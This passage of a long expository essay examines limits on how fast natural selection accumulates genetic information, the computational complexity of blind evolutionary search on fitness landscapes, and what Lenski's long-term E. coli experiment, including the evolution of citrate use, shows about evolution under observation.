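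Actual rates may be much lower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of all 40 bits coming together in one organism is about one in a trillion, so he assumes the organ evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. At the start of each stage, a sixteenth of the population has the right four bits, and that share takes about 130 generations to reach half. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which averages 0.03 bits per generation.

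Mating does not make a 2% advantage grow any faster, so Worden asks how sexual reproduction could possibly speed this up. But his calculation has the stages spread one after another. If they are useful independently, all ten can spread at the same time, and recombination can then bring them together in the same organisms.

### MacKay's model of sex

In chapter 19 of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, the physicist David MacKay (2003) compared how fast selection accumulates improvements with and without sexual reproduction. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. Every generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies, which is called truncation selection. A child in the asexual version is a copy of one parent with a few bits flipped, while a child in the sexual version takes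 some of its bits from each of two parents.

If each genome has G = 10,000 bits and the first genomes are random, their scores average 5,000 correct bits, with a standard deviation of 50. In the asexual population, descendants of the best starting genomes soon take over, and after that only mutation creates new differences. Once 7,500 bits are correct, a random flip is three times as likely to do harm as good. MacKay found that such a population gains up to roughly one bit per generation.

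In the sexual population, two parents with 5,000 good bits each usually differ at about 5,000 positions. At each of these, the child has an even chance of getting the good version, so its score varies with a standard deviation of about 35 even without mutation. Across all the children, the standard deviation is 50. The better half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the first cull raises the mean score by about 40 points. The next few culls each add about 30, because the surviving parents are now more alike. In general, the gain is proportional to √G, where G is the number of bits in the genome. A genome of 100 million bits would gain on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

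Both populations lose half their members each generation. The sexual one improves more per death because each death removes a genome with bad bits at hundreds of positions, and the survivors' good bits then recombine. In the asexual population, good bits that arise in different lines can never be combined, so one line has to displace the other, whose good bits are then lost.

Worden considers additive fitness absurd. A protein's folding is not a sum of contributions from its parts, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one enzyme is missing, so fitness is closer to a product than a sum. The second example is a weaker objection than he supposes, because truncation selection uses only the ranking of organisms, and ranking them by a product of positive factors is the same as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. But the model does fail if a factor is zero or if some parts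 are useful only in combination. Worden is also right that good variants have to be discovered, whereas MacKay's starting population already contains them at every position. The √G rate is best understood as the speed at which a sexual population can exploit variation it already has.

An online comment by Goetz makes it easier to see where the extra bits come from. Dividing a population at random into two groups and learning which is fitter on average yields one bit. But if n organisms compete in pairs, the n/2 contests yield one bit each. Not all of this information ends up in the gene pool, because luck may favour one version of a gene in one contest and the other version in the next. Even so, the number of offspring per pair is not enough to justify the one-bit limit.

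### Building up information and keeping it

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They define information by comparing the outcomes that selection makes likely with those that would be likely without it. If selection always produces the same DNA base at n positions that drift would have filled at random, the genome has 2n bits. The gain per generation is at most

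k × N × C

where k is 1 for asexual populations and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies. In the notation of the Price equation, it is the sum of qw log₂ w over all types. For the three types used earlier, with relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, C is about 0.13 bits.

The older limits, which included C but not N, came from models without chance. Hledík and colleagues show why this made them too strict. If one member of a population of 100 carries a mutation, its descendants have a 1% probability of taking over under drift alone. Selection can make that certain in one generation by letting nobody else breed, which gains log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6. Weak selection raises the probability only slightly, but its cost is so low that it can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is wasteful because much of its effect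 is to speed up the takeover instead of changing which lineage takes over. Similarly, MacKay's model is efficient because truncation selects strongly among organisms but very weakly on any single bit.

Mutation destroys information, so some selection is needed just to preserve what has already accumulated. In a follow-up post, *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky reasoned that each harmful mutation leads, on average, to one death. A very harmful mutation kills its first carrier, while one that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before causing a death. By this reasoning, with one bit of selection per generation and an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per base, evolution could maintain about 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

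Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to confirm this, but the results did not support it. A faster version by Wei Dai suggested that the amount of information a sexual population can maintain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would be enough for the entire human genome. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte limit, though he still thought that around one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

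The inverse square was probably not a bug. Under weak selection with recombination, Hledík and colleagues find that a population can maintain about N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits per unit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate. When Nμ is large this becomes 1/(4μ²), which Chris Watkins had derived in 2008. Under strong selection the figure is only about 0.7/μ, close to the older limits. In one of their simulations, 40 organisms with 1,000 freely recombining genes maintained 88 bits, about 50 times as much per unit of cost as strong selection would have allowed. Each gene held less than a tenth of a bit, because its good version was only somewhat more common than it would have been by chance.

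Asexual organisms, by contrast, can maintain only on the order of ln(N)/μ bits, however much selection they undergo. No one has yet proved a general limit on how much sexual species can maintain, and interactions between genes could make the limit lower than these formulas suggest.

### The budget of the human line

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly 6 or 7 million years ago. At 20 to 25 years per generation, that is about 300,000 generations.

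| Estimate | Rate | Total over 300,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | One substitution per 300 generations | 1,000 substitutions |
| Nei and Felsenstein, k = 1.1 | One per 97 generations | About 3,100 substitutions |
| Ewens, s = 0.01 | One per 20 generations | About 15,000 substitutions |
| Worden, four offspring per pair | 1 bit per generation | 300,000 bits (about 37 kilobytes) |
| Hledík and colleagues, illustrative values | 600 bits per generation | 180 million bits (about 22 megabytes) |

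The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or 6 billion bits. Under Worden's limit, selection could have specified one part in 20,000 of that since the split. The last row, calculated with an effective population of 10,000 and C = 0.03, gives 3%. Hledík and colleagues, who extend their calculation to a million generations and 10% of the genome, think it unlikely that evolution achieved this. Some selection was surely strong and therefore wasteful, and some reversed direction and undid earlier gains.

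Haldane's limit applies only to substitutions driven by selection, so it does not support the creationist argument that humans and apes cannot share an ancestor. TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121* describes Walter ReMine's version of that argument, in which ten million years allow only 1,667 substitutions while the two genomes differ at tens of millions of places. Neutral mutations reach the whole population at the same rate as they arise in each genome. That rate is about 30 per generation on the human line, so drift alone would produce some 9 million changes there. TalkOrigins also dismisses the cost of selection as an artefact of Haldane's assumptions about population size. That goes too far, because Nei and Felsenstein obtained a similar limit without his ideal organism.

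Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, or perhaps 100 million generations. Worden concludes that if a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, its design contains at most 10 million bits. The human brain grew rapidly only in the last 2 million years, so he infers that at most a few percent of its design is new and that the rest is shared with other primates. (He equates the 2 million years with 10,000 generations, but 100,000 is closer.) At the same rate, the whole period since the split from chimpanzees would add 30,000 bits, or 0.3% of the 10 million.

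The percentage is less certain than it looks because it divides one upper limit by another. If brains evolved well below the limit for most of their history, the total is smaller and the human share could be larger. Under the higher bound of Hledík and colleagues, the budget hardly constrains the brain. Most of the brain's design is probably old anyway, but the similarity between human and ape brains is better evidence for that than the speed limit is.

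A small change in design also doesn't imply a small change in ability. One extra round of division in the cells that give rise to neurons would double the number of neurons, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Worden agrees that the growth mostly added more of the same circuits. He is less convincing when he uses the limit to reject the theory, associated with Noam Chomsky, that a single recent mutation gave humans the ability to build nested sentences. He calculates a probability of one in 2,000 that 24 bits of new design would appear by chance in a population of about 8,000. But if each generation has that chance independently, it should happen about once every 40,000 years, and the theory allows up to 200,000 years.

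### Slow per organism, faster per population

Yudkowsky uses these numbers to argue that evolution is inefficient. A gene can spread only by its own reproduction, as if Henry Ford had needed to sell each car to buy the parts for 1.01 more. An improvement in one species doesn't help another, so foxes gain nothing from better snake venom. He repeats the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do in an hour what evolution could not do in a billion years, and says that no sane planner would make random changes and wait 768 rounds for a 3% improvement.

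The comparison leaves out the other mutations that arise while the one improvement spreads. At 30 new mutations per genome, a population of 100,000 produces about 3 million mutations every generation, and over 2 billion in those 768 generations. Most are useless or harmful, but selection acts on all of them at once. In Leonard Nunney's simulations of Haldane's problem, reported in *The cost of natural selection revisited*, the number of beneficial mutations arising per generation, which depends on population size, had more influence on the cost than anything else he varied. One of Yudkowsky's commenters adds that blind search may be worth doing if each round takes little enough time and effort, as it can on a computer.

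Parallel testing has diminishing returns, however. At first, doubling the population doubles the rate at which improvements spread. In larger populations, improvements interfere with one another, because a new one usually arises in an organism that lacks the others and has to compete with them. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, find that this interference sets in when about one improvement per centimorgan spreads through the population every 200 generations. (A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome whose ends are separated by recombination in about 1% of offspring.) Beyond that point, more mutations help very little. The human genome is about 3,500 centimorgans long, so the limit would be around 17 improvements per generation, far above any plausible rate for human ancestors. Their adaptation was more likely limited by a shortage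 of good mutations.

Yudkowsky is right that each trial yields little information. Even the 600 bits per generation in the table come to only 0.06 bits for each of 10,000 organisms, and each trial takes a lifetime. His argument is weaker when he judges how fast a whole population improves by how long one gene takes to spread.

Improvements that depend on one another must spread one after another, however large the population. If each part of an organ is useful only once the previous part is common, a hundred parts that each give a 3% advantage need up to 77,000 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, even if the right mutation is always available as soon as it becomes useful.

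## Which problems can blind search solve in a feasible number of steps?

With unlimited time, one simple procedure can solve any problem whose answers a computer can check. The procedure, called universal search, runs every possible program side by side and stops when one of them outputs an answer that passes the check. The computer scientist Leonid Levin announced it in 1973, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. Short programs get most of the computer's time. In one variant the first program runs on every second step, the second program on every second step of those left over, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. In the standard version, a program's share of the time halves with each extra bit of length. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the cost. If some program p solves the problem, universal search takes at most

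2^(length of p in bits) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

Given enough iterations, universal search finds a solution without needing partial successes or insight into the problem. Only the number of iterations is in doubt. If the shortest good program is 20 bits long, universal search is about a million times slower than that program. The factor is about 10^30 at 100 bits and 10^301 at 1,000 bits. Worden's upper limit for the design of the human brain was 10 million bits, which would give a factor with three million digits.

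Computer scientists usually ask how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Growth like n² or n³ is called polynomial, and growth like 2^n is exponential. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30. Polynomial time is only a rough stand-in for feasible time, since n^10 steps would also be infeasible at this size. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, notes that universal search's slowdown cannot be made polynomial in the program's length unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most experts doubt. A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, conjectures that finding a program with general intelligence takes exponential time, but supports this only with analogies.

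### One algorithm on three landscapes

Unlike universal search, which makes no use of near misses, evolution keeps partial successes. How much this helps depends on the fitness landscape, and is easy to calculate for the simplest evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm starts with a random string of n bits. At each step, it copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy is at least as fit.

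Suppose fitness is the number of ones in the string, and s of the bits are still zeros. The copy is fitter if it flips one of those zeros and nothing else. For any particular zero, the chance of this is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/s steps. Adding the waits for s = n, n − 1 and so on down to 1 gives roughly

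e × n × ln n

steps, which is about 1,250 for n = 100. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) contains a short proof based on the same estimate of progress. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, worked out the smaller terms, which bring the average down to about 1,070. Some 270 of those steps go on the very last bit.

Now suppose one secret string has a fitness of 1 and every other string has 0, like a needle in a haystack. The algorithm accepts every change until it happens to hit the secret string, which takes on the order of 2^100 steps, or about 40 billion years at a trillion steps a second. A cleverer method would hardly help, because even checking the strings one by one, without repeats, would take half of 2^100 tries on average.

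Selection can also do far worse than guessing. Let fitness be the number of ones again, except that the string of all zeros is the fittest. The algorithm almost always climbs to all ones, and from there it has to flip all 100 bits in a single copy, which has a chance of one in 100^100, or 10^200. Hwang and colleagues mention equally hard landscapes, on which the algorithm needs about n^n steps even though checking every string takes only 2^n.

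A landscape is easy when each bit contributes to fitness separately. Dang and Lehre (2026), in *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, point out that interactions between pairs of bits are already enough to encode NP-hard problems, which have no known polynomial-time solution. They classify landscapes by how common misleading peaks are and by how easily a searcher can stay in the valleys between them without falling lower. If the misleading peaks are common enough relative to the valleys, some landscapes in the class cannot be solved in a feasible number of steps by any method that works by testing points.

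Moderate ruggedness is less of a problem, at least for some populations. Dang and Lehre show that on some landscapes an algorithm that always keeps its best string can need exponential time, while others that sometimes lose their best string need only polynomial time. They also study a landscape where fitness is the number of ones in the string, except at a constant fraction of points, chosen at random, where fitness is misleading. A suitably tuned population that can lose its best member still finds the top in polynomial time. Natural populations often lose their best members to drift, so the simple algorithm above is a pessimistic model of them in this respect.

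### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem: averaged over all possible landscapes, every search method that never tests the same genotype twice performs equally well. Suppose there are four genotypes, one of them is fit, and it is equally likely to be any of the four. Finding it takes 2.5 tries on average, whatever order one tests them in. The same holds for larger landscapes if every way of shuffling the fitness values among the genotypes is equally likely, because one can't use the values seen so far to predict where the remaining ones are. On average, hill-climbing then does no better than moving downhill or testing genotypes in random order.

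William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, used the theorem to argue that evolution can't beat blind chance. In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke gives the standard reply that evolution doesn't run on all possible landscapes. Shuffling the fitness values of a real species would put a healthy animal one mutation away from a random string of DNA that codes for nothing. In nature, a genotype one mutation away from a working one usually works about as well, because both follow the same laws of physics and chemistry and share most of their parts.

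The theorem rules out a simple algorithm that is good at everything, so any algorithm's success depends on how well its steps match the structure of its problems. But the theorem provides no way to measure that match in a particular case, and its assumptions don't hold in a world with even a little regularity.

### What selection can learn from a score

Leslie Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which kinds of behaviour a population can evolve in polynomial time. In his model, each situation an organism meets is described by n conditions that are present or absent, and the organism either responds or doesn't. An ideal rule gives the best response in every situation. An organism's performance is the fraction of situations in which it agrees with this rule minus the fraction in which it disagrees. Each generation, selection compares a polynomial number of variants on a polynomial number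 of situations and picks one that does measurably better, or a roughly equal one if none does. A class of rules is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal rule in a polynomial number of generations, whichever rule in the class is ideal.

Suppose the ideal rule is "respond if A and B are both present", and each condition is present half the time, independently of the others. An organism with the rule "A and C" scores 0.5. Adding B raises the score to 0.75, and then dropping C raises it to 1. Each step towards the ideal rule improves the score. Valiant proved that all "and" rules like this one, and the corresponding "or" rules, are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally common.

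Blind search can't find parity rules, such as "respond if an odd number of A, B and C are present", in a feasible number of steps. An organism that uses only A and B agrees with this rule exactly half the time, so its score, which is its correlation with the rule, is 0. Every other wrong list, such as A, B, C and D, also scores 0, so a near miss scores no better than a wild guess. Encoding the rule differently doesn't help, because the squares of any rule's correlations with all the different parity rules add up to at most 1. With 100 conditions there are 2^100 parity rules, and no rule can score 0.01 or more against more than 10,000 of them.

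A learner that sees the individual cases can find a parity rule easily. Each case gives one linear equation about which conditions matter, and a computer can usually solve for all of them with slightly more than 100 cases. Blind selection compresses the same experiences into a single score, so finding the rule is infeasible for it. Machine learning methods that use only averages over many cases have the same trouble with parity as evolution does.

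According to the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of rules is evolvable if and only if it can be learned from correlations alone. A learner of this kind proposes a rule, finds out roughly how well it correlates with the ideal one, and proposes another. It can imitate evolution because it can ask for each variant's score. To show that evolution can also imitate the learner, Feldman constructs variants so that whichever one survives carries the answer to the learner's question in its genome.

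The second half of the proof is a poor guide to biology. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013) notes that the construction may need arbitrarily complex representations, depending on the learning algorithm it imitates. "Evolvable" in this theory therefore means that some arrangement of genes and mutations would work, but real organisms may not have that arrangement. The negative results are more informative because they hold for every arrangement. The construction doesn't have to rely on temporary losses, though. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) shows that a wide range of rules can evolve without performance ever dropping when the mix of situations is fixed.

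What can evolve also depends on the mix of situations. A linear threshold rule adds up weighted evidence and responds if the total is high enough, much like a simple artificial neuron. According to the summary in *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009), such rules are evolvable for a known, fixed mix of situations, but not if the same process has to cope with every possible mix. These results don't settle whether general intelligence can evolve, because general intelligence is the ability to learn many rules, and no single rule is the ideal one. They do suggest that a learner could be easier to evolve than each of the things it learns.

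### Long sequences and repeated restarts

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues are much more pessimistic about how long it takes to discover a new gene. They consider a DNA sequence of L letters and a target region around some ideal sequence. All sequences outside the region are equally fit, so the population drifts at random until it enters. The region can be enormous. With L = 1,000, it might include every sequence that matches the ideal at 500 or more positions.

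Drift almost never finds the target region if it includes only sequences with at most half their positions wrong. A random sequence of four letters differs from the ideal at about three-quarters of its positions. When half the positions are wrong, a mutation is three times as likely to spoil a correct letter as to fix a wrong one, because a wrong letter can change in three ways and only one is right. Mutation therefore pushes the population back toward three-quarters wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues put the expected time to reach the region at about 10^65 steps. Bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations since life began, and even 10^24 separate populations searching for that long would have less than one chance in 10^26 of success. If the region extends to sequences with three-quarters of their positions wrong, a single population needs only about 2,700 steps.

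A "regeneration process" can make the search feasible. In this process, gene duplication or some other rearrangement of the genome would keep producing sequences that are only k mutations from the target. If the sequences have length L, each has a chance of at least 1/(4L)^k of reaching the target directly. Most drift away, but after L × (4L)^k attempts, success is almost certain. For a fixed k, this number is polynomial in L. The process has to keep producing these sequences because the expected time to reach the target from a single one is still exponential.

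However, the number of attempts rises steeply with the number of mutations. For L = 1,000, the formula gives about 6 × 10^13 attempts when k = 3 and 10^39 when k = 10. The process makes discovery feasible only if an existing gene is very close to a useful new one.

Wilke objects that the flat landscape is an assumption, and that enough assumptions of this kind can make the search as fast or slow as one likes. He also calls the solution close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds where the landscape makes success possible. This is a little unfair, because the calculation shows why repeated restarts matter as well as closeness. But he is right that the central question, how near useful sequences are to one another, is empirical. He cites an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the split from chimpanzees, which is hard to reconcile with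 the idea that new functions are typically 10^65 steps away.

The model's treatment of multiple targets has the same weakness. If m targets are scattered at random, each surrounded by a region of half-matching sequences, the lower bound on the search time for L = 1,000 is about 10^54 divided by m. With 10^40 targets, the bound is still more than 10^14 steps. But there are 10^602 sequences of this length, so if one in 10^500 were a target, the bound would be less than a single step. Chatterjee and colleagues accept that functional sequences might be this common at short lengths but doubt it at long ones.

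They also argue that recombination can speed up the search by at most a factor proportional to L. Hwang and colleagues cite a problem that takes exponential time with mutation alone but polynomial time with recombination, so this limit can't hold on every landscape.

### Long climbs without traps

Flat ground and misleading peaks are familiar obstacles to blind search. Less obviously, the climb can be too long, even on a landscape with a single peak and an uphill route to it from every point. In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution*, Kaznatcheev calls a landscape hard if reaching even a local peak takes an infeasible number of steps.

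If each mutation is either always helpful or always harmful, regardless of the other genes, a population needs each helpful mutation only once, so n genes need at most n steps. In Kaznatcheev's "semismooth" landscapes, a mutation can help some genotypes and harm others, but the trap described earlier, in which A and B are each harmful alone and helpful together, cannot occur. These landscapes therefore have only one peak, and every genotype has an uphill path to it that changes only the genes that differ from the peak's.

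Evolution can take a very long route to a fitness peak even when a short one exists. In one example with six genes, the population starts at 000000 and the peak is at 000011, two uphill steps away. But other mutations give a bigger immediate gain. If the fittest available mutation always spreads, the first four genes go through six changes before the last two switch on. Switching on the last two reverses which versions of the first four are best, so the first four take another six steps to return to where they started, for a total of 14 steps. Each further pair of genes makes the population repeat the whole walk, and with 120 genes it takes about 2 × 10^18 steps. At one step per second, that would take longer than the age of the universe.

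Someone who could see the whole landscape would take the two-step route. The delay in this example is entirely due to the lack of foresight. Choosing at random among the helpful mutations avoids this detour, but it also takes exponential time on some other semismooth landscapes.

On some rugged landscapes, foresight wouldn't help if every step had to go uphill. Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) uses the NK model, in which each of N genes contributes an amount that depends on itself and K others. With K = 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) finds such landscapes even when the network of interacting genes is nearly a chain. By contrast, if each gene has two versions and the network is a tree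 (it has no loops), no uphill path is longer than roughly N² steps. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter for efficient local search* (2026) proposes another guide to which landscapes are easy, the size of the smallest set of genes that includes at least one gene from every interaction.

These are worst cases, and Kaznatcheev doesn't claim that they are common in nature, though he suggests some candidates. In yeast, researchers tested 981 single-letter changes to one small RNA gene, nearly every one possible, and found none that raised fitness. Among 207 changes to another gene, two were clear improvements, and more than 160 pairs of mutations interacted in a way that can make paths to higher fitness indirect. The second gene might have a long series of improvements ahead of it. But it could also have room for improvement because laboratory conditions differ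 from those it evolved in.

A population can still make progress on a hard landscape. If the fittest mutation always spreads, the population takes only polynomial time to reach a genotype that no single mutation can improve by more than a moderately small amount. Only the last, tiny improvements take infeasibly long, and genetic drift overwhelms those anyway once their advantage is below about one divided by the population size. Kaznatcheev therefore thinks hard landscapes explain how fitness can keep rising indefinitely, as it seems to in some long experiments with bacteria. Evolution didn't have to reach a peak of any kind to produce human intelligence, so these theorems are weak evidence that intelligence was hard to find.

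### Results that rest on unproved conjectures

Some of these limits are mathematical facts about the models, while others hold only if a conjecture in complexity theory is true.

| Result | Conjecture it needs |
|---|---|
| Counting ones takes about e·n·ln n steps, and a needle takes about 2^n | None |
| All methods are equal on average over all landscapes | None |
| Parity rules are not evolvable in any representation | None |
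| Threshold rules are not evolvable in their natural representation | NP ≠ RP |
| Drift takes exponential time to find a region narrower than three-quarters of the sequence | None, but the landscape outside must be flat |
| Some landscapes have only exponentially long uphill paths | None |
| No evolutionary process of any kind can quickly find a local peak on every NK landscape | Some problems in PLS have no polynomial method |
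| Universal search can't be made polynomial in program length | P ≠ NP |

RP is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly using random choices, with a small chance of missing a solution. PLS is the class of problems where the goal is to find a local optimum and improving steps are easy to recognise. The conjecture about PLS has the broadest conclusion in the table because it covers populations that cross fitness valleys or even plan ahead.

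None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. *On Optimal Inverters*, a survey of Levin's search, applies the search to finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network, but that application assumes a stronger version of the hypothesis, so the refutation undermines it. The conjectures in the table are still open, because they rule out only polynomial methods, and a method can be faster than exponential without being polynomial. But many experts had also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it makes sense to rely mainly on the results that need no conjecture.

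### Evolution that changes its own search

All these calculations fix in advance what a mutation can do. In real organisms, the effect of a mutation depends on how the body develops, and development itself evolves. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolution can get better at evolving in this way. Watson's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* gives the example of an animal's legs. If the front and back legs vary independently, becoming taller takes several mutations, and an animal with only one pair lengthened may be worse off. If growth in all four legs is linked, one mutation can lengthen them together, and there is no fitness valley to cross.

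The links are connections between genes that regulate one another, and they mutate too. Watson compares them to the connections in a neural network, which training strengthens or weakens according to the results. Selection similarly favours connections that raise fitness, so the gene network comes to reflect which combinations of traits have worked. In Lande's equation, this changes the matrix G, which determines how far the population moves in each direction. Later mutations still occur without regard to need, but more of their effects on the body are useful.

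This is a good reply to anyone who calculates evolution's chances as if every letter of DNA varied independently, but it doesn't remove the limits above. Evolution still has to find the useful links by the same blind process, and if the conjecture about PLS is right, even a population with a perfect model of its past would fail on some landscapes. Watson's suggestion that evolution was "very smart" to find good building blocks also goes further than his evidence, which comes from computer models.

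Selection can link the growth of an animal's four legs without foresight. The link might first spread because accidents of growth then affect all four legs equally and the animal doesn't limp. It makes a later increase in height easier only because matching legs are useful then too. If long back legs and short front ones were favoured instead, the same link would still have evolved, and it would get in the way. A process with foresight would have built something different in that case. Selection responds only to the past, so the links it produces help to the extent that new problems resemble old ones.

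Selection can favour a worse search method when a better one lowers fitness in the short term. In experiments with digital organisms, *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* finds that selection on a rugged landscape drives the mutation rate too low for the best long-term progress. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and they harm their carriers at once, while the rare mutation that opens a route to a higher peak may bring no benefit until many generations later. Programmers have also let evolutionary algorithms set their own mutation rates, which worked on toy problems, but on harder ones the rates usually settled at poor values.

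## What have long runs of evolution produced under observation?

Nobody can write down the fitness landscape of a living species, as the theorems about blind search require, so the only direct way to learn what selection will do is to let a population evolve and watch. Biologists have done this with one set of bacteria since 1988, and programmers with self-copying programs for nearly as long.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

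On 24 February 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, in flasks of dilute glucose. Every day, apart from pauses for laboratory moves and the pandemic, someone transfers 1% of each culture to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold until the glucose runs out. This takes about 6.6 doublings, or roughly 2,400 generations a year. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, the bacteria do not exchange genes, so mutation is the only source of variation.

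Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of each population, and the frozen cells stay alive. Researchers can thaw an ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants, or restart evolution from any frozen sample. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reports that the experiment resumed at Michigan State University at 82,000 generations in September 2025, and that the laboratory froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. At the usual pace, the count would reach about 85,000 by December 2026. Two populations are behind the others because of past contamination (Barrick Lab, *80,000 Generations*).

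Fitness in this experiment is a ratio of growth rates. A fitness of 1.7 means that the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times while the ancestor, competing in the same flask, doubles once. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, where t is the number of generations:

hyperbola: fitness = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

power law: fitness = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

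Both curves rise more and more slowly, but the hyperbola cannot exceed 1.70, while the power law has no upper limit. The power law gives 1.46 at 10,000 generations, 1.72 at 60,000 and about 2.25 at a million.

The hyperbola and the power law make different predictions for later generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested these predictions with more than 1,100 competitions in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment*. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a 1.3% rise in fitness and the power law predicted 3.9%. The nine populations they could measure gained 5.1% on average, which is slightly more than the power law predicts and strong evidence against the hyperbola.

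Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the data from the first 50,000 generations, measuring fitness per day instead of per generation. The power law still fitted better than the hyperbola, but its lead is small. In their version of the original per-generation analysis, the power law accounts for 70% of the variation and the hyperbola for 68%. The 2013 paper reported much closer fits because it compared the curves with averages over the populations, which hides the scatter. The bacteria have not reached a ceiling, but a curve fitted to 50,000 generations can't rule one out.

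The slowdown may occur because a mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fit, or because the largest improvements spread first. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that the slowing curve alone is of little use for distinguishing between such models, including some in which mutations don't interact at all.

Several populations evolved faults in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates, and their fitness then rose faster. The opposite happened to the digital organisms whose mutation rates fell too low. A bacterium that never exchanges genes passes on a faulty repair gene together with any good mutations the fault has caused, so the fault can spread with them.

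These bacteria have mostly become better at one fixed task, growing quickly on glucose after a daily transfer. They have also lost abilities that the task doesn't require. All twelve populations, for example, have lost genes for using ribose, a sugar that the flasks don't contain. One population, however, evolved the ability to use a new food.

### The population that learned to eat citrate

The growth medium contains citrate to help the cells take up iron, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. In one flask, a lineage began to do so between 31,000 and 31,500 generations. Its descendants reach about 200 million cells per millilitre, compared with 50 million for bacteria that use only glucose, according to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*.

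A full flask holds about 500 million cells. With 4.6 million bases per genome and roughly one copying error per ten billion bases, about 230,000 new mutations arise each day, so each possible single-letter change arises about once every two months. By generation 31,500, each had arisen around 80 times on average, so the long wait for citrate use must have been for either an unusual kind of mutation or a combination of mutations.

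Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski used the frozen samples to find out which. If citrate use depended only on one very rare mutation, cultures restarted from the ancestor should acquire it as often as cultures restarted from much later samples. Across three sets of replays, citrate use evolved in 17 of more than 3,000 cultures, and all 17 descended from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier mutation had therefore made the step more likely, although that later benefit can't be why the mutation spread. Biologists call this historical contingency, which *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* defines as the dependence of adaptation on a population's history.

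Genome sequencing later showed how the step worked. *E. coli* already has a gene for importing citrate, but it is normally off when oxygen is present. An accidental duplication put a second copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The first bacteria to use citrate this way did so poorly, and further mutations improved them.

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde dispute that the bacteria needed rare preparatory mutations before they could evolve to eat citrate. In earlier experiments with Dustin Van Hofwegen, they obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* in 12 to 100 generations by giving the bacteria little else to live on. They think another strain would probably have evolved the ability quickly in all twelve of Lenski's flasks.

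The two sets of results are compatible, because the replays tested what happens under Lenski's conditions. There, the cells get glucose every day, so a weak ability to eat citrate adds little before the next transfer. In a flask with no other food, the same weak ability lets cells grow instead of starving. The 31,000 generations therefore show how long selection can take when the first, weak version of a useful trait brings almost no benefit, but they are a poor measure of how hard citrate use is to find.

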